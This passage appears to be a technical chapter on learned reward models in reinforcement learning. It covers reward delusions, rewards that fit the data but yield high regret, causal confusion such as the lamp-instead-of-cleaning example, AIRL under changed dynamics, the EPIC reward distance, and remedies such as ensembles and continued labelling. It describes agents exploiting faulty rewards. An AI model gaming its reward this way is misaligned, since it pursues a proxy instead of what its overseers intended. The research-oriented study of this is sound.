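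Longer training between rounds improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of clips explains this. An agent that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds becomes skilled after a few rounds, so most comparisons involve two good attempts. With 20,000 steps between rounds, the clips cover poor, middling and good attempts more evenly. A new agent starts with clumsy, random movements, and the reward model needs training examples of these to guide the agent's improvement.

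This complicates the case for online labelling. New labels keep the reward accurate for the agent's current behaviour but can leave it inaccurate for an agent that is just starting to learn. Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 Atari labels, which might make this worse because it discards the clips most like a new agent's first attempts.

McKinney and colleagues used a grid world to see the faulty rewards directly. It had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, with true rewards between −1 and 10, and the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room. The original agents mostly did so, which left little data about the outer room. The reward networks sometimes predicted high rewards there, which McKinney and colleagues call "reward delusions". When one of these predicted rewards was higher than any in the inner room, a new agent could head for it. Some new agents did much better than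 the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing.

Someone who needs only one policy for one environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method learns a policy from preferences, using the reward as a training aid, and shouldn't count as reward learning.

Some learned rewards can train new agents. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting an existing proxy reward with feedback. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. However, the new glucose-monitoring agent's performance deteriorated when it trained for many more steps than the researchers used when correcting the reward. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of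 steps. This is workable, but a developer who wants to use more computing may also need more feedback.

### Why a reward can fit the data and still fail

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a learned reward with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's return falls far short of the best possible. Suppose, for example, that a robot can take route A, B or C, with true rewards of 10, 5 and 0. The learned reward is correct for A and B but is 11 for C. If C makes up one in 1,000 of the training examples, the average error is only 0.011. An agent that maximises the learned reward always takes C, so its regret is 10, the largest possible.

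For this dataset, a slightly lower average error would rule the mistake out. C can look at least as good as A only if the errors on A and C add up to at least 10. Each route makes up at least one in 1,000 examples, so the average error would have to be at least 0.01. But if C made up only one in a million examples, the average error would have to be below 0.00001 to rule the mistake out, so no fixed error is low enough for every dataset.

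Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons gives little warning, because 1,000 random comparisons from the original dataset would include route C only about twice. Reinforcement learning then moves the agent to route C because its predicted reward is highest. McKinney and colleagues cite a related finding by Bai and colleagues, whose reward model for language predicted human preferences less accurately for responses with higher predicted rewards.

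#### Features that go along with good behaviour

The reward model in the route example had too few examples of C. A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from plentiful examples if two features always occur together. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this systematically. Irrelevant features, noisy labels and missing information about the state all made reward models more likely to learn the wrong reward. Optimising such a reward took the agent outside the training data, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

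Suppose people compare clips of a robot cleaning a table, and a lamp is on in every clip with a clean table and off in every clip with a dirty one. Let the learned reward give *a* points for a clean table and *b* points for the lamp being on. When one clip has a clean table and the other a dirty one, only the sum *a* + *b* affects the predicted preference. A reward with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 predicts that people choose the clean table 88% of the time, and so does a reward with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish these two rewards, however many are collected.

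An agent trained on the second reward can switch on the lamp instead of cleaning the table. A new kind of comparison, between a clean table with the lamp off and a dirty table with the lamp on, would reveal the mistake. The correct reward predicts that people choose the clean table 88% of the time, and the mistaken one predicts 12%. With online labelling, the judge starts to see dirty tables with the lamp on once the agent exploits the mistake, but if the reward model is frozen, the mistake stays uncorrected.

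*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal. The usual example is CoinRun, a game whose training levels always have a coin on the right. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, even though the game's reward is correct. A good reward model therefore does not ensure that a trained policy behaves well in a new environment. However, an agent that has the reward can use it to retrain there.

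### When the environment changes

Retraining on a learned reward in a changed environment works only if the reward still describes the goal. Rewards learned from demonstrations often don't, because demonstrations can't rule out potential-based shaping, and the shaping may depend on how actions worked in the old environment.

The basic version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) rewards each action according to how good it was in the training environment. If the expert always went through a gap on the left of a wall and the gap is now on the right, the learned reward still favours going left, into the wall.

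Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled from the dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward however the dynamics change. They prove that a learned reward has this property if both it and the true reward depend only on the current state, and the learned reward leads to optimal behaviour in the training environment. The proof also requires that any two states be linked by a chain of states in which both members of each neighbouring pair can follow from the same earlier state. They also prove that a reward disentangled from all dynamics must depend only on the state.

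The first test of whether AIRL's learned rewards hold up in new situations used randomly generated tasks with 16 states and 4 actions. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a new policy trained on it performed optimally after the dynamics changed. When the learned reward also depended on the action, the new policy was only marginally better than random.

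Fu and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, to run, and shrank and disabled its two front legs. The original robot ran sideways, but the changed one had to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. A new agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to do this and scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the original robot scored −59 and a version of adversarial IRL that evaluates whole trajectories scored about −44, and neither made the robot move forwards.

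Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the situation stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. A likely reason is that the true reward includes a penalty for large actions, which a reward based only on states can't represent directly. The same problem would arise for someone who wants to limit energy use or wear on a motor.

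### Comparisons and demonstrations under the same change

Comparisons can in principle separate the goal from the dynamics better than demonstrations can. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Adam Gleave and colleagues, tests this directly in the moving-wall maze designed by Fu and colleagues, where a policy from the original maze runs into the new wall.

Gleave and colleagues trained one reward on synthetic comparisons and two with AIRL. For reference, they trained a fourth directly on values of the true reward. They then trained new agents on each frozen reward, in both the original maze and the changed one. The table gives average returns over nine runs, measured by the true reward. Values closer to zero are better.

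| Source of the reward | Agent trained alongside it | New agent, original maze | New agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Values of the true reward | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The reward learned from comparisons worked about as well as the true reward in both mazes. The agents that had trained alongside AIRL's rewards also did well, but every type of AIRL reward failed to train new agents. The rewards failed even in the original maze, so moving the wall can't be the main cause.

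Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards were reasonable for the steps its own policy took but not for the different steps an agent starting from scratch would take. This follows from adversarial training, in which the discriminator compares the demonstrator with the current policy. Near the end of training, both follow almost the same path, so the latest data doesn't show how to reach that path from elsewhere. GAIL is an extreme case because its discriminator ideally ends with the same output everywhere.

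Fu and colleagues, however, reported that agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the changed maze. Gleave and colleagues found AIRL slower and less stable to train than the other methods, so results with it may depend on implementation details or luck. The experiment by Gleave and colleagues is good evidence that AIRL's rewards are less dependable, but not that they always fail.

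The test is also small, uses error-free synthetic labels, and covers only an adversarial method of learning from demonstrations. T-REX, by contrast, always trains its policy on a frozen reward, and its predicted returns stayed accurate well beyond the ranked demonstrations in five of eight games. A reward learned from varied data may transfer better than one learned from a single expert's path, whichever kind of feedback people give.

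### Measuring a reward without training an agent

Training new agents takes a lot of compute, and an agent can score poorly even when the reward is good. Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two rewards directly. It removes the effect of potential shaping from each reward and then calculates how strongly the results correlate.

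To remove shaping, the method first finds m(s), the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and M, the average of m(s) over all states. It then replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Suppose a task has two states, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.9. Moving from X to Y earns 1, and every other step earns 0. Shaping this reward with a potential of 0 at X and 10 at Y makes it look quite different, but the formula gives the same result for both versions.

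| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.275 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 0.225 |
| Y to Y | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of steps. It is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ or, therefore, the distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this kind of measure as ideal for recognising equivalent rewards whose numbers differ.

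Measured on a sample of random movements in the maze, the reward learned from comparisons was at a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.99. AIRL's rewards were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, or correlations of about 0.35 and −0.20. These distances were consistent with the scores of the new agents, including those in the changed maze.

EPIC can also detect differences that don't affect behaviour in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid with a dangerous cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends, both rewards have the same best policy, so training an agent would suggest they are equivalent. But if the agent can slip, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a small penalty to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

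#### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the best policy for the learned reward is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and γ is the discount factor. K measures coverage: at no time may the best policy for either reward take any step more than K times as often as the step occurs in the sample.

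The guarantee is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 (so ‖R‖ is 1) and γ is 0.99, the largest possible regret is 200. At a distance of 0.07, the bound is 112 with perfect coverage (K = 1) and 224 with K = 2, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 200. The agreement between distances and scores in the maze is better evidence for EPIC than the bound is.

Poor coverage is a problem in practice too. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that equalled the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. An agent trained on this reward scored −30.4 in the original maze. When measured on the expert's movements, the designed reward's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, no more than the estimated distance between the true reward and an identical copy. The distance was 0.017 on random movements and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random movements.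 Only the mixture revealed the problem, because it combined expert movements, which took the agent round the wall, with random ones, which took it off the direct path.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies a different weakness in EPIC, which averages over random next states and so includes steps that can't happen, such as jumping from one end of a maze to the other. A learned reward was not trained on such steps, so its values for them are unreliable. The paper proposes a distance called DARD that accounts for the dynamics, and Yu and colleagues describe it as more accurate and more predictive.

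A large EPIC distance doesn't always mean that an agent will perform badly. In another small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that longer training increased the distance from the true reward without making new agents perform worse. Yu and colleagues report that a later family of distances, STARC, gives upper and lower limits on the loss of performance.

All these distances require a true reward, which real tasks don't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting a group that agrees. This could catch mistakes that only one method makes, but rewards learned from the same clips might all give points for the lamp. In that case, inspecting the reward itself may help more. Yu and colleagues describe a technique that makes a picture of a reward easier to interpret by reshaping the reward without changing its best policy.

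### Making learned rewards more robust

The best-supported remedy is to keep collecting labels whenever an agent trains on the reward, including when the agent is new. A developer can start with an old reward model and correct it as the new agent exposes its mistakes. This takes people's time whenever someone reuses the reward, and it can't correct mistakes that judges don't see. The developer should also keep comparisons of poor and middling attempts in the dataset to help the next agent.

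Averaging several reward networks takes fewer resources. In the two-room grid world, McKinney and colleagues replaced a single network with five, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The change hardly affected the original agents, so a researcher who looked only at them would have missed the benefit.

Averaging helps because false rewards in unfamiliar places differ from one network to another. Suppose each network's predictions for 200 unfamiliar cells vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction will be about 13.7 on average, above the best true reward of 10. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the highest prediction to about 6.1, so the false reward no longer attracts the agent. But if all five networks learned to reward the lamp, their average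 will reward it too. McKinney and colleagues also caution that what works in such small tasks may not work in larger ones.

In 2020 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and others tried asking people about hypothetical behaviour. They used a learned model of the environment to generate varied trajectories for people to judge. As McKinney and colleagues note, the method needs such a model, and it assumed that people give numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

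A developer can also limit how far the policy moves from behaviour that people have judged, or stop training early. The overoptimisation curves show why this can help, but they don't give the stopping point for a new task. Occasionally asking people to compare the current policy with an earlier one would show whether the policy is still improving.

Training one reward model on many tasks could expose it to a much wider range of situations. If its training data included lamps both on and off across hundreds of unrelated tasks, the data would provide evidence that people don't care about the lamp. In 2025, Yu and colleagues listed such "reward foundation models", which would score varied inputs, including limb movements, as a direction for future research.
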